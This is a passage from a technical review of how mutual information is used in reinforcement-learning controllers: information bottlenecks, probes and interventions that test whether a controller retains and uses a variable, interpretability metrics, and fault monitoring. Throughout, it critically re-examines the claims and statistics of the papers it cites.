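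Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised the variational upper bound instead. They increased the penalty gradually, because a strong penalty from the start prevented the agent from learning a good policy. They trained a simulated humanoid with its mass and joint damping scaled by factors between 0.8 and 1.25, then tested it with factors from 0.5 to 1.55. With the best penalty, average reward on the unseen settings was about 30% higher than without a bottleneck. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, tightening the bottleneck helped the agent handle new pole lengths and forces up to a point, after which performance dropped sharply.

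Lu and colleagues warn that the encoder's noise can occasionally produce an unusual code and a wrong action. They suggest reducing the noise after training, but that would let more information through, so the bound measured in training would no longer apply.

### Robust Predictable Control

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, set a limit for a whole sequence of states. Their controller learns to predict each code from the previous code z and action a, and pays only for what the prediction missed. If s′ is the new state and z′ its code, the cost of a step is

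log p(z′|s′) − log m(z′|z,a)

where m is the learned prediction. Training subtracts this cost from the reward and adjusts its weight until the average meets the chosen limit. The controller can therefore save bits by making better predictions or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. In a driving simulation, controllers with a tight limit overtook less often and kept a greater distance from the car in front.

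Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, two of them with camera images. The baselines used a fixed r, and one of them also had an LSTM. On a walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the new method got a return of 3,562, the LSTM baseline 1,978, and the other baselines about 530. The limit applied to each method's bound on the information, so the true amount of information was not necessarily the same. With a fixed r, the bound counts information again even if earlier codes already contained it, as in the example of the repeated signal, so the baselines may have had less information available.

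The controllers also did better than the baselines when many observations were missing, because they could act on predicted codes instead. On a four-legged robot, controllers with tighter information limits performed better with heavier bodies, slippery surfaces and deliberately altered observations. The main drawback Eysenbach and colleagues report is that controllers limited to few bits often get less reward on the task they were trained for.

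They also prove a bound on how much return a controller can lose if it runs entirely on predicted codes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is informative only when the information limit is below 0.02 nats per step, or about 0.03 bits. The tests with missing observations used limits of 0.1 and 3 bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good results there.

The cost measures information that flows from states into codes, which can be less than the mutual information between the two sequences. Suppose each code is a fair coin toss, independent of the current state, and the robot steps left on heads and right on tails. The cost is zero if the predictor also gives heads and tails equal probability. But the robot's movements reveal every toss, so over 100 steps the states and codes share 100 bits. The paper presents its bound as a limit on this mutual information, but that is wrong when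 codes affect later states. The flow into the codes is still the more relevant quantity for a claim about what a controller takes from its surroundings.

### Control-sufficient representations

More recently, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the bound to memory in *Observations Meet Actions*. They trained simulated robots whose mass or other physical properties changed between episodes. An encoder compressed the last ten steps into a noisy code. Training penalised the variational bound and pushed apart codes from robots with different properties. They aimed for a control-sufficient code, one that lets a controller perform as well as if it knew the hidden properties.

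The properties varied by factors of 0.75 to 2 in training and 0.5 to 2.5 in the tests. The table compares average returns with those of a controller that received the ten steps uncompressed and with the best of six other methods.

| Task | Compressed history | Uncompressed history | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 365 | 419 | 384 |
| Hopper | 1,234 | 1,477 | 1,266 |
| Walker | 1,652 | 1,742 | 1,763 |
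| HalfCheetah | 3,129 | 2,178 | 2,832 |
| Ant | 1,965 | 102 | 1,741 |
| Humanoid | 2,106 | 698 | 2,080 |

Gu and colleagues' method has the highest return in only three of the six tasks, with a small lead on Humanoid, although they write that it dominates five. Compression lowered return somewhat on the three simplest robots and raised it on the three more complex ones, where the uncompressed history was harder to learn from.

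They also claim that if a code gives the right value for every action under every possible setting of the hidden properties, it must identify those properties as well as the history allows. This is not true if, for example, a hidden property determines whether an object rolls left or right and both outcomes are worth the same. A code can then ignore the property and still give the right values. Control can therefore require less information than identifying the environment. For example, Li and colleagues' robot handled objects without remembering their mass.

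The controllers in Gu and colleagues' study also received the current state without noise, so the bound covers only what they took from the history. You and Liu (2024), in *Multimodal Information Bottleneck for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Sensors*, penalise the information in a noisy code, but their controller acts on the representation from before the noise is added, so the bound doesn't limit the controller at all. The bound was also incomplete for Dong and colleagues' recurrent predictors, because the noise affected the output but not the state that the network carried forward.

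### Situations missing from the sample

The bound is an average, so it can be low even if the controller responds strongly to a rare event. If a warning light comes on at random in one step out of 10,000, a code that perfectly indicates whether the light is on carries only about 0.0015 bits per step on average. When r equals the average distribution of codes, the divergence from r is about 13 bits on a step with the light on. The largest per-step divergences can therefore reveal the response, provided the light came on in the sample.

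Limiting the information a controller uses does not limit its reliance on features that never vary in the sample. In the ball-catching task, the wall behind the ball had the same brick texture throughout training, so the robot's code could carry no information about the texture, however much the controller relied on it. The task-driven policy did better than the ordinary one on six of seven new textures, but with one of them it still ended up 1.2 metres from the ball.

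The controller's behaviour also changes the sample. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate the penalty from stored past experience, some of which comes from earlier versions of the controller. Gu and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error. If the new policy makes every course of events at most 10% more or less likely, and there are 100 possible settings of the hidden properties, the information about those settings can change by up to 0.62 bits. The designer should therefore measure the bound again on new episodes to support a claim about the finished controller.

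### Information stored in the environment

A controller can also store information outside its network. Suppose a robot with a clock but no memory sees a ten-digit binary cue for ten steps, and its code carries one digit per step. If the first digit is 1, the robot raises its arm by half of the arm's range. If the second is 1, it raises the arm by a further quarter, and so on. The arm ends at one of 1,024 possible heights, which records the whole cue even though the code carried at most 1 bit per step. After the cue disappears, the robot can read the digits back from the height of its arm.

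A limit on memory or on bits per step doesn't prevent this. A limit on the total information flowing into the codes is harder to get around, because the digits count toward it when the robot first reads them and may count again when it reads its arm. The wall in the lava task reduced the need for information differently, by putting the robot in a known position.

Even a valid limit on the total information a controller uses doesn't determine which information it uses. A driving controller limited to 1 bit per observation could use that bit to register whether the car in front is braking, or whether a pedestrian is wearing dark clothes.

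## Can mutual information serve as an interpretability check on a learned controller?

A valid lower bound on mutual information can show that a learned controller retains a particular variable. To show that the controller doesn't retain it, an experimenter needs an upper bound or a direct comparison of hidden states. Neither bound shows whether the controller uses the variable. To test that, the experimenter has to change the hidden state and observe what the controller does.

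An interpretability check tests a claim about what a trained network retains or uses. People make four kinds of claim about a variable V, such as a cue the controller saw earlier, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller retains V | A positive lower bound on I(h;V), or a probe that predicts V in new episodes | High total information about the input |
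| It does not retain V | An upper bound near zero, or hidden states that stay identical when only V changes | An estimate or probe score near zero |
| It uses V | Predicted changes in action when the experimenter changes V in the hidden state | High I(h;V) |
| Its internal behaviour has changed | A probe fitted before the change fails afterwards on the same inputs | A different I(h;V) on different inputs |

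### A cue that a linear probe can't find

Suppose a controller receives a cue c, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its hidden state has two units. One stores a random bit k, the key, and the other stores c XOR k, which is 1 when c and k differ. Together the units carry 1 bit about the cue, but neither carries any on its own. No linear probe can do better than guessing, as in the earlier example of usable information.

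A small nonlinear probe would detect this cue, and so would a plug-in estimate from a few hundred samples, but both can fail on a larger version. Suppose the state has 30 binary units with random values, except that the number of active units is odd if the cue was 1 and even if it was 0. The full state still carries 1 bit about the cue, but any 29 of its units carry none. There are about a billion possible patterns, so 10,000 samples will contain hardly any repeats, too few to estimate pattern frequencies by counting. A neural critic would have to learn the odd-even rule, which is very hard to do by gradient descent with so many units.

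A lower bound of zero is therefore compatible with any amount of information. A claim that information is absent is easier to defend if the designer built an upper bound into the controller with a noisy encoder.

If a controller is deterministic, an experimenter can compare pairs of histories that differ only in V, feeding both the same later observations. If the two hidden states end up identical to the last digit, V has not affected the final state. This test would detect the odd-even code, since changing the cue while holding the random bits fixed changes the state. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all end in identical states, the experimenter can be 95% confident that V affects the final state in fewer than 0.3% of such pairs. Someone may still be able to guess V from the state if it retains other inputs that are correlated with V.

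### Memory and the current observation

A controller with no memory can also contain information about an old cue. Suppose a robot sees a light at the start of a corridor and steers into the left or right lane accordingly. Forty steps later, the controller computes its activations from the latest camera image alone, but that image shows which lane the robot is in, so the activations still reveal the cue. I(h;V) is 1 bit because the robot's position has stored the cue.

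Conditional mutual information separates the two sources. If o is the current observation,

I(h;V|o) = H(V|o) − H(V|h,o)

This is the information that the hidden state adds about V once o is known. In the corridor, the image leaves no uncertainty about the cue, so both terms are zero and the apparent memory disappears.

However, a recurrent controller that did remember the cue would also score zero, because its memory would only repeat what the image shows. To tell it apart from a memoryless controller, the experimenter has to weaken the link between cue and lane. If the robot ends up in the wrong lane 10% of the time, the image leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the cue. The memoryless controller still scores zero, but one with perfect memory scores 0.47 bits. If the experimenter assigns the lanes at random, the memoryless controller still scores zero and the one with perfect memory scores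 1 bit.

Conditioning can also increase the information. If the hidden state contains only c XOR k and the current image shows k, then I(h;V) is zero but I(h;V|o) is 1 bit.

A practical check is to train one probe on the observation and another on the observation and hidden state together, then compare their losses on new episodes. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information the hidden state adds. If the image-only probe extracts information from the images poorly, the hidden state will appear to add more than it does.

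### Retention and use

A controller can retain a variable without acting on it. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, the unit can store the cue perfectly and have no effect on the controller's actions. The best agents trained by Lambrechts and colleagues retained far more information about their position in the maze than they needed to choose their actions.

The actions themselves limit how much hidden information can matter. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses the inequality

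H(A|S) ≥ I(A;Z|S)

for robots that learn from human demonstrators, where Z is something the demonstrator can see but the robot's cameras can't. For a trained controller, A can be the action, S the current observation and Z everything in memory. An experimenter can then train a model to predict a discrete action from the current observation alone. The model's average loss can't be lower than H(A|S), so a loss of 0.1 bits means that memory adds at most 0.1 bits about the action on average. A poor model makes this limit looser but doesn't invalidate it.

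Even a limit of zero wouldn't prove that the controller ignores its memory. If the lane always matches the cue, an observer can predict the action from the lane even when the controller reads the cue from memory. An experimenter can settle the question by running the controller through two histories that differ only in V, then swapping the hidden states at the same step while leaving the observations unchanged. If the robot that saw "left" now turns right, the difference between the states affects its choice.

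The two-unit code shows why mutual information can fail to detect that a controller uses information, as well as that the information is present. Suppose the controller decodes the cue from the two units and turns accordingly. Flipping either unit reverses the turn, and flipping both leaves it unchanged. Each unit therefore affects every decision, although neither alone has any mutual information with the action.

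Interventions can mislead too. Exchanging whole states transfers everything that differs between them, so the two histories should differ only in V. A state edited by hand may be one that the network never produces, and the network's behaviour may then change only because its next layer receives abnormal input. The experimenter should predict a specific change, such as a right turn instead of a left, and check that exchanging states from two histories with the same V doesn't produce it. The test also has to last until the robot's action should depend on V, because during a wait the robot may keep still whatever the cue was.

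*ReSteer* (2026) applies a similar idea to a controller's input. It concerns robots that follow verbal instructions, and measures how much information the instruction provides about the action in a fixed state s. For two equally likely instructions, this is

I(A;L|s) = ½ D[π₁‖m] + ½ D[π₂‖m]

where π₁ and π₂ are the distributions of actions under the two instructions, m is their average, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The value is 0 if the instruction makes no difference and 1 bit if the two sets of actions don't overlap. Because the experimenter chooses the instruction, a positive value shows that it affects the action. *ReSteer* treats this as a necessary condition for redirecting the robot from one task to the other. It isn't sufficient, since a robot can respond to a new instruction and still fail to carry it out.

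### The mutual information gap

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022) used mutual information to measure how easily people could interpret a controller. Wang, Xiao and colleagues reasoned that a controller is easier to understand if each neuron corresponds to one strategy, such as recovering from a slip. Nobody knows a network's strategies in advance, so they trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the state of the environment. Each route through a tree is a set of conditions, such as "the joint is below this angle and turning faster than this", and they treated each route as a strategy.

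The mutual information gap is an average over all routes. Each route's gap is the difference between the information its most informative neuron carries about it and the information the next most informative neuron carries, divided by the entropy of the route. If a route has an entropy of 1 bit and the two best neurons carry 0.9 and 0.2 bits about it, its gap is 0.7.

Routes can be correlated, which would lower the gap even if every neuron had a single role. A neuron that detects slow running, for example, also provides information about fast running, because the robot can't do both at once. Wang and colleagues corrected for this with conditional mutual information, counting only what the second neuron reveals about a route beyond the route it matches best. They couldn't calculate this directly, so they used a lower bound:

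I(z;P|Q) ≥ max(0, I(z;P) − I(P;Q))

where z is the second neuron's activation, P is the route in question and Q is the route that z matches best. Since the gap subtracts this quantity, using a lower bound can only make the gap too large.

Wang and colleagues tested six kinds of small network on balancing a pendulum, running in simulation and driving from camera images. They compared the gap with three measures of explanation quality: the number of routes per neuron, the length of each route and the number of different symbols in it. The table gives the range of rank correlations across these three measures. A positive value means that a larger gap goes with simpler explanations.

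| Task | Mutual information gap | Variance of each neuron's activation within a route |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.43 to 0.51 | −0.15 to 0.04 |
| Running | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| Driving | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.31 to 0.37 |

The gap agreed with explanation quality better than the variance did, except on one of the three measures for running. The neural circuit policy, a sparsely wired recurrent network, had the largest gap in both running (0.22, with the next largest at 0.19) and driving (0.39, with the next largest at 0.20).

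The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the driving correlations come from only six networks, and with six points a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The strategies and the measures of explanation quality also came from the same decision trees, so the two sides of the comparison weren't independent. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people understood shorter explanations more quickly, but they did not test whether people understood these controllers.

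The explanations were also often wrong. When Wang and colleagues inferred a route from a neuron's activation, the actual state satisfied only 24% to 47% of the route's conditions in the pendulum task and 48% to 62% in the other two tasks.

The gap measures how information is divided among neurons, not whether the network has it. Both units of the XOR code would score zero for the cue. Rotating the joint activations of two neurons can eliminate a large gap without changing the layer's total information, because a rotation is invertible. The gap can therefore detect some changes in a network's code that I(h;V) can't.

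### Information between states and actions

In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a target and measured its behaviour without examining the controller's internals. They divided the distance to the target into 1,000 cells and the arm's movement commands into 343 actions, then counted how often each combination of cell and action occurred. Over 200,000 training steps, the mutual information between state and action rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, while the arm's attempts shortened from about 450 steps to about four.

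The rise is probably real, because sampling error inflates the early estimate more than the later one. If ten states were equally common and all 343 actions were equally likely in each, plug-in counts from 5,000 steps would still give about 0.5 bits instead of zero. With 200,000 steps, at the end of training, this error would be about 0.01 bits. Much of the initial 0.84 bits may therefore be sampling error, and the true increase may be larger than the measured one.

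Reid and colleagues describe the final policy as nearly deterministic, noting that the mutual information of 2.83 bits is about 64% of the state's entropy. But the action's entropy was 6.68 bits, so knowing the state left 3.85 bits of uncertainty about the action, about as much as a choice among 14 equally likely actions. Their counts included exploratory actions from early training, so the finished policy may have been more predictable. These measurements describe what the arm did in each state but don't show what its network represented, and the network had no memory.

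They then froze the policy and added noise either to its actions, to imitate a faulty motor, or to its observations, to imitate a faulty sensor. S′ is the next state.

| Change in information | Noisy actions | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;A) | +0.003 bits | −0.058 bits |
| I(A;S′) | −0.177 bits | −0.668 bits |
| I(S,A;S′) | −0.119 bits | −0.589 bits |
| I(S;S′) | −0.80 bits | −1.83 bits |

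The abstract describes a pronounced drop in the coupling between state and action when the sensor fails, but I(S;A) fell by only 0.058 bits. Sampling error could easily account for that. Each value comes from 2,000 steps, and the number of different actions in those steps fell from about 150 to 61. If there were 27 equally common states, and the actions were also equally common and independent of the state, that change alone would lower a plug-in estimate from about 1.4 to 0.7 bits.

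The other measures fell much further, but they fell for both faults, so telling the faults apart depends mainly on how far the measures fall. When the variance of the action noise was ten times larger, I(S;S′) fell by 1.32 bits, closer to its fall under sensor noise. A severe motor fault could therefore look like a mild sensor fault. The sensor noise was also extreme, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres in a workspace 1 metre wide. Reid and colleagues report detailed results from one training run and say that three others looked similar.

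In a follow-up, *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) monitored 21 agents that controlled a simulated running robot. They divided I(S,A;S′) by the sum of the entropies of S, A and S′, and tracked this ratio and three related quantities. At least one of the four measures raised an alarm in 89.3% of 168 trials with faults such as stronger gravity or noisy sensors, compared with 44.0% for reward. The median delay was also shorter, at 42 windows compared with 184 for reward.

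Much of that difference may come from false alarms. A measure raised an alarm if it moved more than three standard deviations from its baseline in any window after the fault began. A normally distributed measure does this by chance in 0.27% of windows. Each run had about 120 separate windows after the fault. If the windows were independent, one measure would raise a false alarm in about 28% of fault-free runs of that length, and four independent measures would do so in about 73%. Hafez and colleagues used four related measures, which lowers the 73%, but did not measure false alarms on separate fault-free runs. The fairer comparison is between reward and the individual measures, which detected 69% to 73% of faults.

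They also interpret the ratio's typical value, 0.33, as an unavoidable penalty for any responsive agent. But if S, A and S′ have equal entropies, and S and A together determine S′, the ratio is exactly one third even when the agent ignores its observations.

High mutual information between observation and action doesn't show that a controller is good. *Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search* (2020) gives the example of a controller that chooses a medical scanner's next measurement. If it chooses a different measurement for each of 128 images, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 7 bits, even if every choice is bad.

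### Probes in an interrupted drone

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden state itself and also intervened on it. An LSTM steered a simulated drone past ten moving aircraft. In some flights, a supervisor took over the steering for 10 or 20 steps, while the LSTM kept updating, and then handed back control. For each interrupted flight, Conrad and colleagues ran another with the same start and the same random traffic but no interruption.

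They used linear probes, which measure the information a linear decoder can use. A score of 1 means perfect decoding. In uninterrupted flights, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's current position. They scored 0.72 to 0.84 for its position and its distance to the nearest aircraft ten steps earlier, and 0.55 to 0.64 for the same variables 30 steps earlier.

Conrad and colleagues take the scores for earlier steps as evidence of memory, but the current observation could explain the position scores. It includes the distances to the edges of the flying area, which reveal where the drone is now. The drone moves only 1.5 metres in ten steps, and the area is 20 metres wide. If drones flew straight and were spread evenly over the area, guessing that the drone had not moved would score about 0.97 for its position ten steps earlier and 0.70 for 30 steps earlier.

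There is better evidence that the task requires memory. A memoryless controller succeeded in only about 10% of flights with three other aircraft, while the LSTM's success rate exceeded 75% at every stage of training. The direction and distance of the destination were visible for only five of every 45 steps.

After an interruption, a probe trained on uninterrupted flights may fail because the hidden state has lost information or because it represents the information differently. Suppose such a probe scores 0.80 on ordinary states and 0.50 on interrupted ones. If a new probe trained on interrupted states scores 0.75, most of the drop came from the change in representation. Conrad and colleagues made this comparison by training separate probes on each kind of flight. They also calculated a corrected score that subtracts the estimated error due to that change.

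On the corrected measure, most variables were harder to decode after an interruption, especially past variables and the controller's next action. Flights with larger losses on this measure also failed more often. In the quarter of flights with the smallest losses, 39% failed although the matching uninterrupted flight succeeded, compared with 54% in the quarter with the largest losses. The association remained after controlling for how far the interruption had moved the drone, the error in its heading and its distance from other aircraft. However, a lower score on a linear probe doesn't prove that information is gone.

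To test whether the altered memory affects behaviour, the researchers inserted the LSTM's hidden and cell states from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, keeping the drone's position and current observation the same. Collisions rose by 4.6%, which shows that the controller's behaviour depends on what the LSTM carries forward.

However, the transplant doesn't show that interruption damaged the memory. The interrupted drone had flown a different path, so even a perfect record of that flight would be wrong for the drone that received it. A useful control would transplant the memory from another uninterrupted flight that ended equally far away. The experiment also replaced the whole memory, so it can't show which variable mattered.

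### A checking procedure

Suppose a light indicates one of two doors to a delivery robot, and someone claims that the robot remembers which door until it reaches a junction. A defensible check of this claim has seven steps.

1. Name the variable and the claim. Here V is the door, and the claim is that the robot retains it until the junction and then uses it to choose a turn. The experimenter should also list everything that could carry V, including an LSTM's cell state and the position of the robot.

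2. State the distribution. Mutual information is an average over particular episodes, so the result applies only to those routes, sensor conditions and policies. To compare two versions of the controller, run both on the same recorded observations, so that a change of route isn't mistaken for a change in memory.

3. Test the estimator on a known answer. One way is to replace one unit in the recorded hidden states with a copy of a new random bit that is flipped 19% of the time, which carries 0.3 bits about the original. The estimator should find about 0.3 bits. Repeating the test with the copy hidden behind an XOR shows whether the estimator can also find a nonlinear code.

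4. Shuffle the doors between episodes, which should bring the estimate down to about zero, and repeat the measurement on an untrained network. Spiridonov and colleagues included a shuffled control to measure how well their decoders could fit data without any real structure. Training and test data should come from different episodes. In 100 episodes of 100 steps, there are 10,000 hidden states but only 100 independent values of V, and a probe that recognises an episode can recall its door.

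5. Use two estimators that fail in different ways. *PoLAR* (2026), a study of learned codes for robot actions, reports InfoNCE and a Barber-Agakov estimate on held-out data, along with a probe. Its Barber-Agakov estimate treats the numbers in a ten-step action sequence as independent. If a robot repeated the same action ten times and the code carried 1 bit about it, this method could count that bit ten times. InfoNCE wouldn't, though its ceiling can make it too low. A large disagreement is a reason to distrust both numbers.

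6. Condition on the current observation. If the camera already shows which door the robot is heading for, start the robot from positions unrelated to the cue.

7. Intervene. Exchange hidden states between two otherwise identical runs with different doors, and check that the robots exchange turns at the junction. Exchange states between runs with the same door as a control.

The first five steps can support a claim that the controller retains information. Conditioning tests whether the information comes from memory, and the intervention tests whether the controller uses it. A claim that the information is absent still needs an upper bound or the comparison of paired histories.

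### When is mutual information worth measuring?

A probe is often a simpler way to show that a network retains a variable than an estimate of mutual information. If a probe predicts the door correctly in 95% of new episodes, the network retains that information, and an estimate in bits adds little. Estimating all the information in a wide hidden state is much harder than testing for one binary variable.

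Mutual information is useful when a probe would need too many assumptions. It captures nonlinear codes without requiring the experimenter to guess their form, provided the estimator can detect them. Li and colleagues used its units to compare their measurement with the task, and so could tell that their readout had missed part of a robot's memory. Mutual information is also invariant, so the information penalty in Pacelli and Majumdar's theory stays the same when a designer describes the robot and its environment in different but equivalent coordinates. An upper bound on mutual information also limits what any decoder could recover, and no number of failed probes can establish such a limit.

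Mutual information can also expose changes that entropy misses. In *RAGEN-2*, Gui, Jin and colleagues studied language models trained to act over several turns. Some models produced varied reasoning for each input, so its entropy was high, but they used the same templates whatever the input was, a failure the paper calls template collapse. If a model picks from the same eight equally likely templates for every input, the entropy is 3 bits and the mutual information between input and reasoning is zero. Measuring both quantities therefore distinguishes template collapse from variety that depends on the input, though high mutual information wouldn't show that the reasoning was correct or that it determined the model's actions.
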